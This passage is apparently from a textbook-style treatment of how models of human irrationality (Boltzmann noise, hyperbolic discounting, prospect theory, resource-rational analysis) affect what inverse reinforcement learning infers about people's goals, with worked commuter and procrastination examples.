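Similar options also distort what a robot learns from a demonstration. The Boltzmann formula gives the demonstrated route a low probability when many other routes resemble it, so the robot learns too little from it, and too much when few do. Bobu and colleagues tested a correction for similarity by having 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then inferring their preferences repeatedly using different samples of alternative routes. With one demonstration and a small sample, the correction usually made the inferred preferences more consistent. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, it made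 them less consistent. The correction also requires someone to choose which features make two routes similar.

### Beta and the scale of the reward

Values of 2, 1 and 0 with a beta of 1 give the same choice probabilities as values of 20, 10 and 0 with a beta of 0.1, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves the exponents unchanged. However much data we have on choices, we can estimate only the product of beta and the scale of the reward, not each separately.

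In the toll example, beta was 0.25 because we counted time in minutes. Counting in hours would have made it 15 without making the commuter any more rational. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right beta is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the reward. The same redundancy arises when developers train a language model on a learned reward and penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so they gain nothing by tuning both.

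This also makes it hard to compare people. Suppose one commuter takes the quicker road on 90% of days and another on 60%. The second may be more prone to error, or may just care less about saving ten minutes. If we assume they care equally, we can say who is more reliable, but we can't check that assumption from the records.

We can still estimate trade-offs without knowing how rational people are, provided that their errors follow the formula. Suppose a planner fits the formula to trips with various tolls and travel times. The fit gives one number for travel time, which is beta times the utility lost per minute, and another for tolls, which is beta times the utility lost per pound. Dividing the first by the second cancels beta and gives the amount in pounds that commuters would pay to save a minute.

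### Errors that last

The Boltzmann formula treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If we already know that the person only wants a short walk, the formula will give route B a high probability on the fifth day, despite the four earlier mistakes.

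Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of separate trips. A policy $\pi$ has probability proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. Bad policies start out less likely, but a bad policy becomes more likely as we watch someone follow it.

In a simplified version with two routes, suppose 27% of people habitually take A, 73% habitually take B, and each group keeps to its habit nine days in ten. If we see someone take A four days in a row, we can be almost certain that A is their habit, so the chance that they take A on the fifth day is about 90%. That chance was 32% before we saw any trips, and it would still be 32% if each day's choice were independent of the others.

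They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens they tried, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, though it learned about each player from less than three minutes of play. It was also better for training an artificial partner, at least when the partner played with a simulated human.

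These results are strong evidence against independent errors, and they fit the behaviour of the London commuters who kept to their usual routes until the strike. But the players' goal was clear from the rules. If we don't know what someone wants, four days on route A could reflect habit or a liking for the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to improve inferences about rewards too, but left this for later work.

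Errors may also shrink as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann formula describes an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. A newcomer who tries every route once is acting sensibly, but the formula with a fixed beta would classify most of those trips as mistakes. The paper instead models a learner whose reward estimates approach the true rewards over time.

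### Varying beta

Beta can vary between choices. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes it depend on the situation, so a person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. Work from 2026 goes further and tries to give less weight to choices that people probably got wrong.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a separate beta for each feature of a task. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. If feature $l$ has weight $w_l$ in the reward and the movement scores $\phi_l$ on it, the exponent in the formula becomes $\sum_l\beta_lw_l\phi_l$. A $\beta_l$ of zero means the teacher ignored feature $l$.

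The scale problem is more awkward here. Only the product $\beta_lw_l$ affects the choice, so a teacher who doesn't notice the distance to a person makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues address this by having the robot tell the teacher which features it is unsure about, then ask the teacher to compare two movements with those features in mind. They can then assume that the teacher is paying attention. In a user study, both the explanations and a better choice of questions helped the robot recover the intended reward.

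Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower beta for individual comparisons used to train language models. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the answer a person preferred reflects a bias of this kind. The comparison then gets

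$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-D))},$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which beta falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, an answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a beta of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 30,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated human comparisons in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. A small language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed beta, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted betas. The adjusted training made no significant difference on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

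The judge accounts for most of the improvement. For kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed beta. Accuracy rose by at most one point for the four kinds where the judge did little better than guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to give the opposite of the right answer.

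The method still treats bias as noise, although biased errors are not random. Even setting beta to zero only removes a comparison's influence on the reward function, and doesn't make it evidence for the other answer. If biased comparisons outnumber correct ones by three to one, each biased comparison must have less than a third of the weight of a correct one for the correct answer to get the higher reward.

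Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is fair for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer, but discounting someone's view of which of two condolence letters is kinder would be much harder to defend.

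## Systematic errors and the wrong goals they suggest

Random slips tend to cancel out if we watch someone for long enough, but repeated errors do not. Take the commuter choosing between the £3 bridge and the free ring road, which takes ten minutes longer, and suppose this commuter values an hour at £20. The toll then lowers utility by 9 units, so the bridge is better by 1, and with beta at 1 the commuter takes it on 73% of days. If $p$ is the share of days on the bridge, the Boltzmann formula lets us work back to the difference in value:

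$$V(\text{bridge})-V(\text{ring road})=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

After ten trips this estimate could be well off. After a thousand it will be close to 1, and we can recover the £20.

Now suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the bridge takes three minutes longer than it does. They will choose as if it were worse by 2 units, and take it on only 12% of days. We know the real travel times, so we assume the toll puts them off. We wrongly conclude that they value their time at £15 an hour, and become more certain of this as we watch more trips.

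*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Hyperbolic discounting is one formula for how the value falls:

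$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ is the person's impatience. If $k$ is 1 per day, £10 now is worth 10 and £15 tomorrow is worth $15/2$, or 7.5, so the person takes the £10. If both payments are ten days further off, they are worth $10/11$, or 0.91, and $15/12$, or 1.25, so the person would rather wait for the £15. But when the tenth day comes, the same person will take the £10.

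Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting instead, where each day of delay multiplies the value by the same number $\gamma$. The £15 is then always worth $1.5\gamma$ times as much as £10 a day earlier, so the preference never reverses. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other kind of discounting guarantees this consistency.

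Their example is a gym membership. Joining has a value of $-1$, exercising the next day has a value of $-16$, and the benefit the day after that has a value of $30$. With $k=1$, the plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the start, so the person joins. The next day, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so the person doesn't exercise. An observer who assumes consistent planning might conclude that some people just like owning a gym membership. Someone who foresaw the change of mind would not join, and the observer might conclude that this person had no interest in getting fit.

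Skalse and Abate point out that it isn't obvious which plan is best for this person, because the person's view on the day they join conflicts with their view at the gym. They also prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot learn enough about such a person's rewards to identify the best policy, even with the right discounting formula and unlimited data.

Many experiments have found that people's choices between earlier and later payments fit the hyperbolic formula better than the exponential one. But people may choose this way because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same pattern in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex.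 So someone who takes £10 today over £15 tomorrow may be impatient, or may have misjudged how much they would value the later payment.

### Gambles and losses

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and they don't weight results by their actual probabilities. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value of gaining or losing an amount $x$ is

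$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0,\end{cases}$$

and the weight on a probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a probability-weighting parameter, not a discount factor. It is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The number 2.25, usually written $\lambda$, measures loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these values from the choices of 25 graduate students.

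Suppose someone can win $110 or lose $100 on the toss of a coin. The gain has a value of 62.6 and the loss a value of −129.5. The weights on a 50% chance are 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, so the gamble is worth

$$0.42\times 62.6-0.45\times 129.5\approx -32,$$

and the person turns it down. They would go on refusing until the prize reached about $274. But the formula also gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%. A ticket with a 1% chance of $500 therefore seems as good as $18.60 for certain, although it pays only $5 on average.

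An observer who assumes that people maximise expected utility will misread the refusal. The observer will infer that an extra dollar would be worth at most ten elevenths as much to the person if they were $210 richer. If the person would turn down the coin toss at every level of wealth, these declines compound. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who did this would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone values money that way, so something other than the value of money must explain the refusal.

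One pair of questions from the 1979 paper tests how people weight probabilities. Most people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question is the first with every probability divided by four, so giving both answers violates the independence axiom. In the 1992 formula, lowering the probability from 100% to 80% reduces its weight from 1 to 0.61, but lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26.

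Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The evidence was weakest for the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses.

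Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers and expected utility theory for 44%. The comparison favours prospect theory, which allows roughly three of the four possible pairs, while expected utility allows two. Random answers would therefore fit the two theories about 75% and 50% of the time. But if people maximised expected utility with independent random errors, their answers should fit the theory at least half the time, so the 44% suggests that many of the errors are in the same direction.

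Researchers disagree much more about loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient ($\lambda$) of 1.955. An earlier analysis of 19 studies put it at 1.31.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022) argue in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that a common way of measuring $\lambda$ exaggerates it. Researchers offer coin tosses with a fixed gain and various losses, then divide the gain by the smallest loss that a person refuses. Someone who will risk $25 but not $50 to win $100 gets a $\lambda$ of 2. If the possible losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100, people who answer at random get an average $\lambda$ of about 3.5, because most of the losses are smaller than the gain.

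In Zeif and Yechiam's repeat of an earlier experiment of this kind, only 23% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When the losses ranged equally far above and below $6 and came in random order, 51% accepted. Across their studies with such balanced lists, loss aversion was absent for small amounts, very weak at around $40 ($\lambda=1.16$) and moderate at $100 ($\lambda=1.54$).

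Loss aversion may also be less common outside universities. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues) surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US and found that about half would accept gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70–90% of people as loss averse. A model that gives everyone a $\lambda$ of about 2 would therefore be wrong about many people. If someone risks $100 to win $90, the model will treat this as a surprising error or a sign that they badly want the prize.

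It is also unclear whether these patterns have much to do with risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, with riskless versions, such as 10% of $25 for certain. People seemed to weight probabilities and avoid losses even in the riskless versions, so Oprea attributes much of the behaviour to mistakes. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) replied that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answered that the similarity remains among the other 25% if we compare means rather than medians.

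The formulas might predict people's choices equally well whether loss aversion is a preference or a miscalculation. But a financial adviser who treats it as a preference will keep a client's money in cash, while one who treats it as a miscalculation will explain the odds.

### Nine days to write a paper

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans show how procrastination can mislead inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either relaxes or works, which finishes the task but carries a penalty of 1 unit. Finishing brings a reward of $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day she has delayed. She relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The algorithm has to estimate $R$ from her daily choices.

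Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumes that she plans optimally apart from random errors, and estimates the size of those errors. The other also allows that she may discount hyperbolically. After six days, the first model gives a very high probability that $R$ is less than 1, which would mean the task is not worth her trouble. The second never gives this a high probability.

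Simple arithmetic shows why six days is enough. If the task is worth doing, an optimal planner does it on the first day, because waiting makes the outcome slightly worse. A planner that makes random errors is still slightly more likely to work than to wait on any given day, so the probability that it waits six days in a row is below $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64. If the task isn't worth doing, we would expect the planner to wait all six days.

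When Alice finally works on the ninth day, the first model's estimate of $R$, which had been confidently wrong, jumps back to roughly where it began. The easiest way to explain eight days of waiting followed by work is that she chooses almost at random, and random choices give no evidence of what she wants.

Hyperbolic discounting explains her behaviour without any randomness. Suppose the reward is worth 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and that $k$ is 1. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3=0.33$. She therefore plans to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone the work any longer, so she does it, because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not working.

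Alice could have used help on the sixth day, but an assistant relying on the first model would have stopped reminding her about the paper.

Evans and colleagues found that people allow for temptation when they judge what someone wants. They showed 120 people a character who went to a vegetarian café twice. One group then saw a map on which the character walked towards the café but turned into a doughnut shop on the way. The other group saw the character take a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. Both groups gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation.

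In another experiment, a character went to a doughnut shop on two of three trips and took the long route to the café on the other. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. Of 50 people, 54% agreed. That is too close to half to show that most people make this inference, but it suggests that people don't just count visits.

### What the person didn't know or forgot

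When Evans and colleagues left out the earlier trips to the café, people most often gave other explanations for the route, such as that the character didn't know about a closer doughnut shop or preferred the one further away. On another map, where a noodle shop was closed, some participants thought the character had set out for noodles and had to settle for the café.

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If we assume people know everything relevant, we have to conclude that this person wanted a walk. Someone might also take a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation suggests a different goal.

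Forgetting is even harder to model. If someone repeatedly forgets their passwords and resets them, a computer recording their key-presses might infer that they intend to keep resetting passwords. A standard model of limited information covers what a person has not yet seen, but doesn't explain why they forget one string of characters and remember another.

We can also be wrong about what people are able to do. If someone uses a wheelchair and the station has no lift, but we think they could have taken the train, we may infer that they strongly dislike trains.

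### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a lot of accurate data may not correct a mistaken inference about a person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the correct goal could predict all 100, but it will score lower if small errors about how the person pursues that goal make it wrong on just two days. A researcher who chooses the model that predicts better will then choose the wrong one.

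If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the wrong model will predict that the person carries on with the boring task. We might catch the error sooner by looking at details, such as whether someone studying for an exam revises the topics likely to come up. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but note that theories of an underlying mechanism don't always improve predictions. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, but language models built around such trees were worse at predicting the next word than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

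The available records make long-term goals even harder to detect. Websites have only short records of many people, and their longer records cover only online activity. A site may log a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that follows.

More varied data would help with the shortcut, but not always with the underlying problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. Although the theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, we doubt it because of what we know about addiction.

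### Small errors and known biases

People have little opportunity to make such errors in many tasks. Steinhardt and Evans accept that we can treat someone choosing their favourite photos from a screen as knowing everything relevant, and that recordings of an expert parking a car suit inverse reinforcement learning well. In both tasks, the person can see all the options and finds out the result almost at once.

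Small errors in the model may also do only limited harm. The commuter who thought the bridge took three minutes too long led us to estimate £15 an hour instead of £20. If they had been wrong by half a minute, we would have estimated about £19. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a more general version of this. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and $\hat\theta$ for our estimates of them, then under certain conditions

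$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right].$$

The left side is the average squared error in the estimates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, and $c$ depends on how sharply choices respond to the reward. The main condition is that choices respond to rewards in a consistent direction. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them switch to vanilla.

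Hong and colleagues prove that, without that condition, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions we observe, which real biases are unlikely to do. In simulations of several common biases, and with demonstrations from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

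A noisy optimiser with Alice's preferences would be less than 50% likely to wait on any given day, but she waited on eight days out of nine. The standard model therefore predicts her behaviour badly, so the bound allows a large error in the estimate of what she wants.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that a bias can help us infer a person's goals if we know what the bias is, which is a more surprising point in the model's defence. They simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, including hyperbolic discounting, overoptimism and looking only a few steps ahead. With enough data and the right amount of bias, seven of the eight made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a simple version of prospect theory's value function.

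Systematic errors can help an observer infer a person's preferences. In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same with any of the four, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and this halved the observer's uncertainty. Random error can help in a similar way. An observer can learn how much better the bridge is from a commuter who takes it on 73% of days, but only that it is better from a perfect optimiser who always takes it.

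These gains depend on the observer knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the results were often worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small prize because a larger one is more than four steps away, and an observer who assumes noise will infer that they don't much want the larger one. An observer who knew the kind of bias often did better than one who assumed noise, even when wrong about the bias's strength.

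All the people in these experiments were simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Observers of real people would also have to learn those people's biases from their behaviour, which is difficult.

Alice's nine days show how useful this knowledge could be. If she were perfectly rational and did the task on the first day, we would learn only that $R$ is more than 1. If we know that she discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$ and always expects to stick to her plans, we can infer that $R$ is less than 3 from her waiting until the last day, and more than 2 from her doing the task that day. If we wrongly assumed $k = 2$, we would conclude that $R$ is between 3 and 5. That is too high, but we would still know to keep reminding her about the paper.

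## Optimising with limited time and attention

Hyperbolic discounting, prospect theory and false beliefs about traffic each correct one part of the standard model, but we cannot use them to predict what other errors people will make. Some psychologists and economists have instead looked for a common source of error. Thinking takes time and attention, so people who spend little of either on a decision may be using them well, even if they could have made a better decision. On this view, people optimise how they spend time and attention on decisions, rather than the decisions themselves.

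### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. They decide what would be good enough, then look at the options one at a time. Simon called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has a choice of seven gambles. Every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

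In 1961 the economist George Stigler proposed that people do maximise, but count the cost of searching. Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Flats score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and each viewing is as unpleasant as losing 2 points. If the best flat so far scores $r$, one more viewing improves on it by an average of

$$\frac{(100-r)^2}{200}\ \text{points}.$$

This is more than 2 as long as $r$ is below 80, so the flat hunter should take the first flat that scores 80 or more. On average, this takes five viewings and gets a flat scoring 90, for a net score of 80. Holding out for 95 would give a better flat but a net score of only 57.5.

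A satisficer who wants a score of 80 would behave exactly the same way. But Stigler's flat hunter has to know how the scores are distributed and solve an equation, while Simon's might just remember the last flat and lower the standard after a few disappointments. We could tell them apart by deducting 8 points for each viewing. Stigler's flat hunter would lower the standard to 60 at once, but Simon's might need several more viewings to reach it. The two theories can also agree. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

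### Choosing how to think

Stigler counted the cost of gathering information but not the cost of thinking about it. Lieder and Griffiths count both. They call a mental procedure resource-rational if it has the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of running it:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid h]\Big).$$

Here $H$ is the set of procedures the person's brain can carry out, $u$ is how much the person values the resulting decision, and the cost is what else they could have done with the time and attention. The person doesn't have to solve this equation. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and childhood development have usually produced a good procedure already, and that it is often a simple rule.

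Their method has five steps. Researchers first state the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. They then assume a set of basic mental operations, such as recalling an example, and specify how much time and effort each one takes. Next they work out which procedure built from those operations best balances the quality of its results against the time and effort it uses. They compare its predictions with what people do and how long people take. If the predictions are wrong, they revise the problem, the operations or the assumed time and effort and start again, unless the assumptions are already realistic enough.

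A little thought can be better than a lot. Suppose roadworks have closed the commuter's usual routes. One of the two diversions will be ten minutes quicker, and the commuter pulls over to think. Imagining how the traffic will go takes half a minute and points to the quicker road 70% of the time. The commuter can do this several times and go with the majority. If the attempts are independent, the majority of three is right with probability $0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3$, or 78%. The table shows the average minutes saved compared with taking the slower road, minus the time spent thinking.

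| Attempts | Chance of choosing the quicker road | Net saving, 10 minutes at stake | Net saving, 60 minutes at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 6.5 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 78% | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 5.9 | 47.7 |
| 11 | 92% | 3.7 | 49.8 |
| 21 | 97% | −0.8 | 47.9 |

The commuter should imagine the journey once before driving off if ten minutes are at stake, and eleven times if an hour is. An observer who ignored the time and attention that thinking takes would see the commuter choose the slower road on 30% of the days when ten minutes are at stake, and might conclude that the commuter hardly cares about ten minutes.

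Edward Vul and colleagues did a related calculation for someone who makes one decision after another and wants the most reward for their time. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Vul's team found that a single mental sample is best if carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. This may explain probability matching. If one lever wins 70% of the time and another 30%, people often press the first on about 70% of tries and win 58% of the time, though they would win 70% by always pressing the first. Someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it would behave like this. The model also predicts that people will choose the better lever more consistently as the prize grows, and experiments have found that they do.

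### Stopping an adjustment early

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it stopped on. People then estimated the percentage, and their answers were too close to that number. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, and suggested that people start from the number and adjust too little.

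Stopping early can be sensible, because each adjustment usually helps less than the one before. Suppose an estimate starts 10 minutes from the truth and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. A person loses 10 points for each minute of error and 12 points for the time each adjustment takes. The first three adjustments reduce the error penalty by 20, 16 and 12.8 points. The fourth would reduce it by only 10.2, so it is best to stop after three, with an error of about 5 minutes. If the time penalty were halved, six adjustments would be worthwhile and the error would fall to 2.6 minutes.

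Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to penalties in this way. Participants saw ten past departure times of a bus, learned when a passenger had reached the stop, and marked on a timeline when they thought the passenger would leave. Depending on the round, they lost either 30 points or none for each second of thinking, and either 10 points or none for each unit of error. The experimenters assumed that the average estimate was $a+b(x-a)$, where $a$ is the starting guess, $x$ is the actual departure time and $b$ is the share of the distance from $a$ to $x$ that people cover. In a second experiment, they first asked whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, to see whether people would use that time as their starting guess instead. The table gives $b$ for the 24 people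 in the first experiment and the 43 in the second.

| What cost points | Own starting guess | Supplied starting time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 30% |
| Time only | 20% | 25% |
| Errors only | 58% | 44% |
| Both | 43% | 32% |

In both experiments, people covered less of the distance when slowness was penalised more heavily and more of it when errors were, as the theory predicts. But almost any theory predicts that people will be less accurate when they hurry. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each penalty, they cannot tell whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

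The theory's prediction is more exact for the rounds in which people lost points only for time. The best response was to click at once without adjusting, but people still covered 20–25% of the distance. Perhaps they wanted to be right for its own sake, in which case the experimenters did not know how much an error mattered to them. The percentages are also hard to read as a measure of bias, because nobody could know exactly how late a bus would be. Even the best possible forecaster would guess too early for the latest buses, and under the formula this would appear as incomplete adjustment.

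It is also doubtful that people started from the times the experimenters supplied. These were three minutes after the first bus was due and three minutes after the second, which would put them 20 minutes apart on one of the example timetables. If people had started there and covered 30% of the distance, their average estimates would have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by two.

Other research has cast doubt on adjustment too. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of it in the standard task, and notes that a number can influence people even when it appears too briefly to notice. If adjusting takes effort, tired people should adjust less and so show stronger anchoring. An earlier experiment had found less adjustment in people whose mental resources were depleted, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that anchoring was no stronger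 in people who were groggy after being woken at night. So the bus experiments are good evidence that people trade accuracy for speed, but weaker evidence that this trade-off causes anchoring.

### Paying to look ahead

Researchers can better control what people give up by thinking if they deduct points for each step. In the planning version of a task called Mouselab, a participant chooses one of six routes on a screen. Each route passes through three locations, each hiding a gain or a loss. The participant can click on any location to reveal what it hides, but loses one point per click. The experimenter can see from the clicks what the participant considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

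Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *How do people learn how to plan?*, analysed 39 people who each solved 31 of these problems. The experimenters had arranged the rewards so that the best strategy was to look at the ends of the routes first, which most people find counterintuitive. Twenty-five people did well from the beginning and ended at an average of 39 points per problem. Five started at −15 and improved to 40. The other nine hardly learned at all, starting at −6 and ending at −1.5.

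For 18 of the 39, the rule that best explained when they stopped clicking was a noisy version of satisficing:

$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(m-\theta)/\tau)},$$

where $m$ is the expected total for the best route found so far, $\theta$ is the total that the person considers good enough, and $\tau$ sets how erratically they apply this standard. For another ten, the standard fell with each click. Lieder and Griffiths say that resource-rational models of planning predict such a fall, which suits the ten better than the 18. Jain and colleagues also tried adding a hidden mental cost for each click to their model of how people learn to plan, and it made the predictions neither better nor worse.

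Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning in such experiments achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between making good decisions and saving time, but their individual steps matched those of the best strategy only about 55% of the time. This suggests that many strategies do nearly as well as the best one. If so, people have little reason to find the best one, and a researcher who assumes they have found it will often predict the wrong click. As Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, evolution and learning can select strongly only between procedures that differ in how well they work.

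### Reasoning well from a blurred picture

People may also reason well from an imperfect picture of the world. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, a recent study from Oxford, looked at how people learn which of several options pays best. A simple learner updates an estimate $v$ after each outcome $o$ by

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\alpha(o-v),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the best option keeps changing, $\alpha$ should be high, because old outcomes soon become irrelevant. If the outcomes merely vary at random, $\alpha$ should be low, because one surprising result means little. The experimenters varied both kinds of uncertainty across six blocks without telling participants. People chose the best option on 71% of trials. They adjusted well to real changes, but failed to lower their learning rates as they should have when outcomes became more random.

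To find out why, the researchers built a model that learned optimally and then "lesioned" it, damaging one part at a time to see which version behaved most like the participants. The closest match was a model that tracked randomness only coarsely and treated random variation as real change. When the researchers reclassified trials using this damaged model's estimates, people's learning rates turned out to adapt as they should. So people seemed to respond sensibly to an inaccurate estimate. The researchers also measured participants' pupils to gauge their uncertainty independently of their choices.

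The reviewers, whose reports appear with the study, thought that the researchers had considered too few alternatives. A damaged model might fit better just because it was more flexible, so they requested a comparison that penalises complexity. They also asked whether a simpler learning model could also explain the pupil data. The researchers promised the comparison and tried two other kinds of model. Neither reproduced people's behaviour, though the researchers accept that a different version might. Both reviewers were satisfied. But the researchers chose the damage to the model because it matched people's behaviour, and with enough kinds of damage to choose from, we could describe almost any mistake as a rational response to a false belief.

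### Costs, goals and past environments

The same problem affects assumptions about how long each attempt takes. Eleven attempts are best for the commuter when an hour is at stake and each attempt takes half a minute, but also when ten minutes are at stake and each attempt takes five seconds. For any odd number of attempts, some time per attempt makes that number optimal, so a researcher who can choose the time after seeing the behaviour can call any amount of thinking rational.

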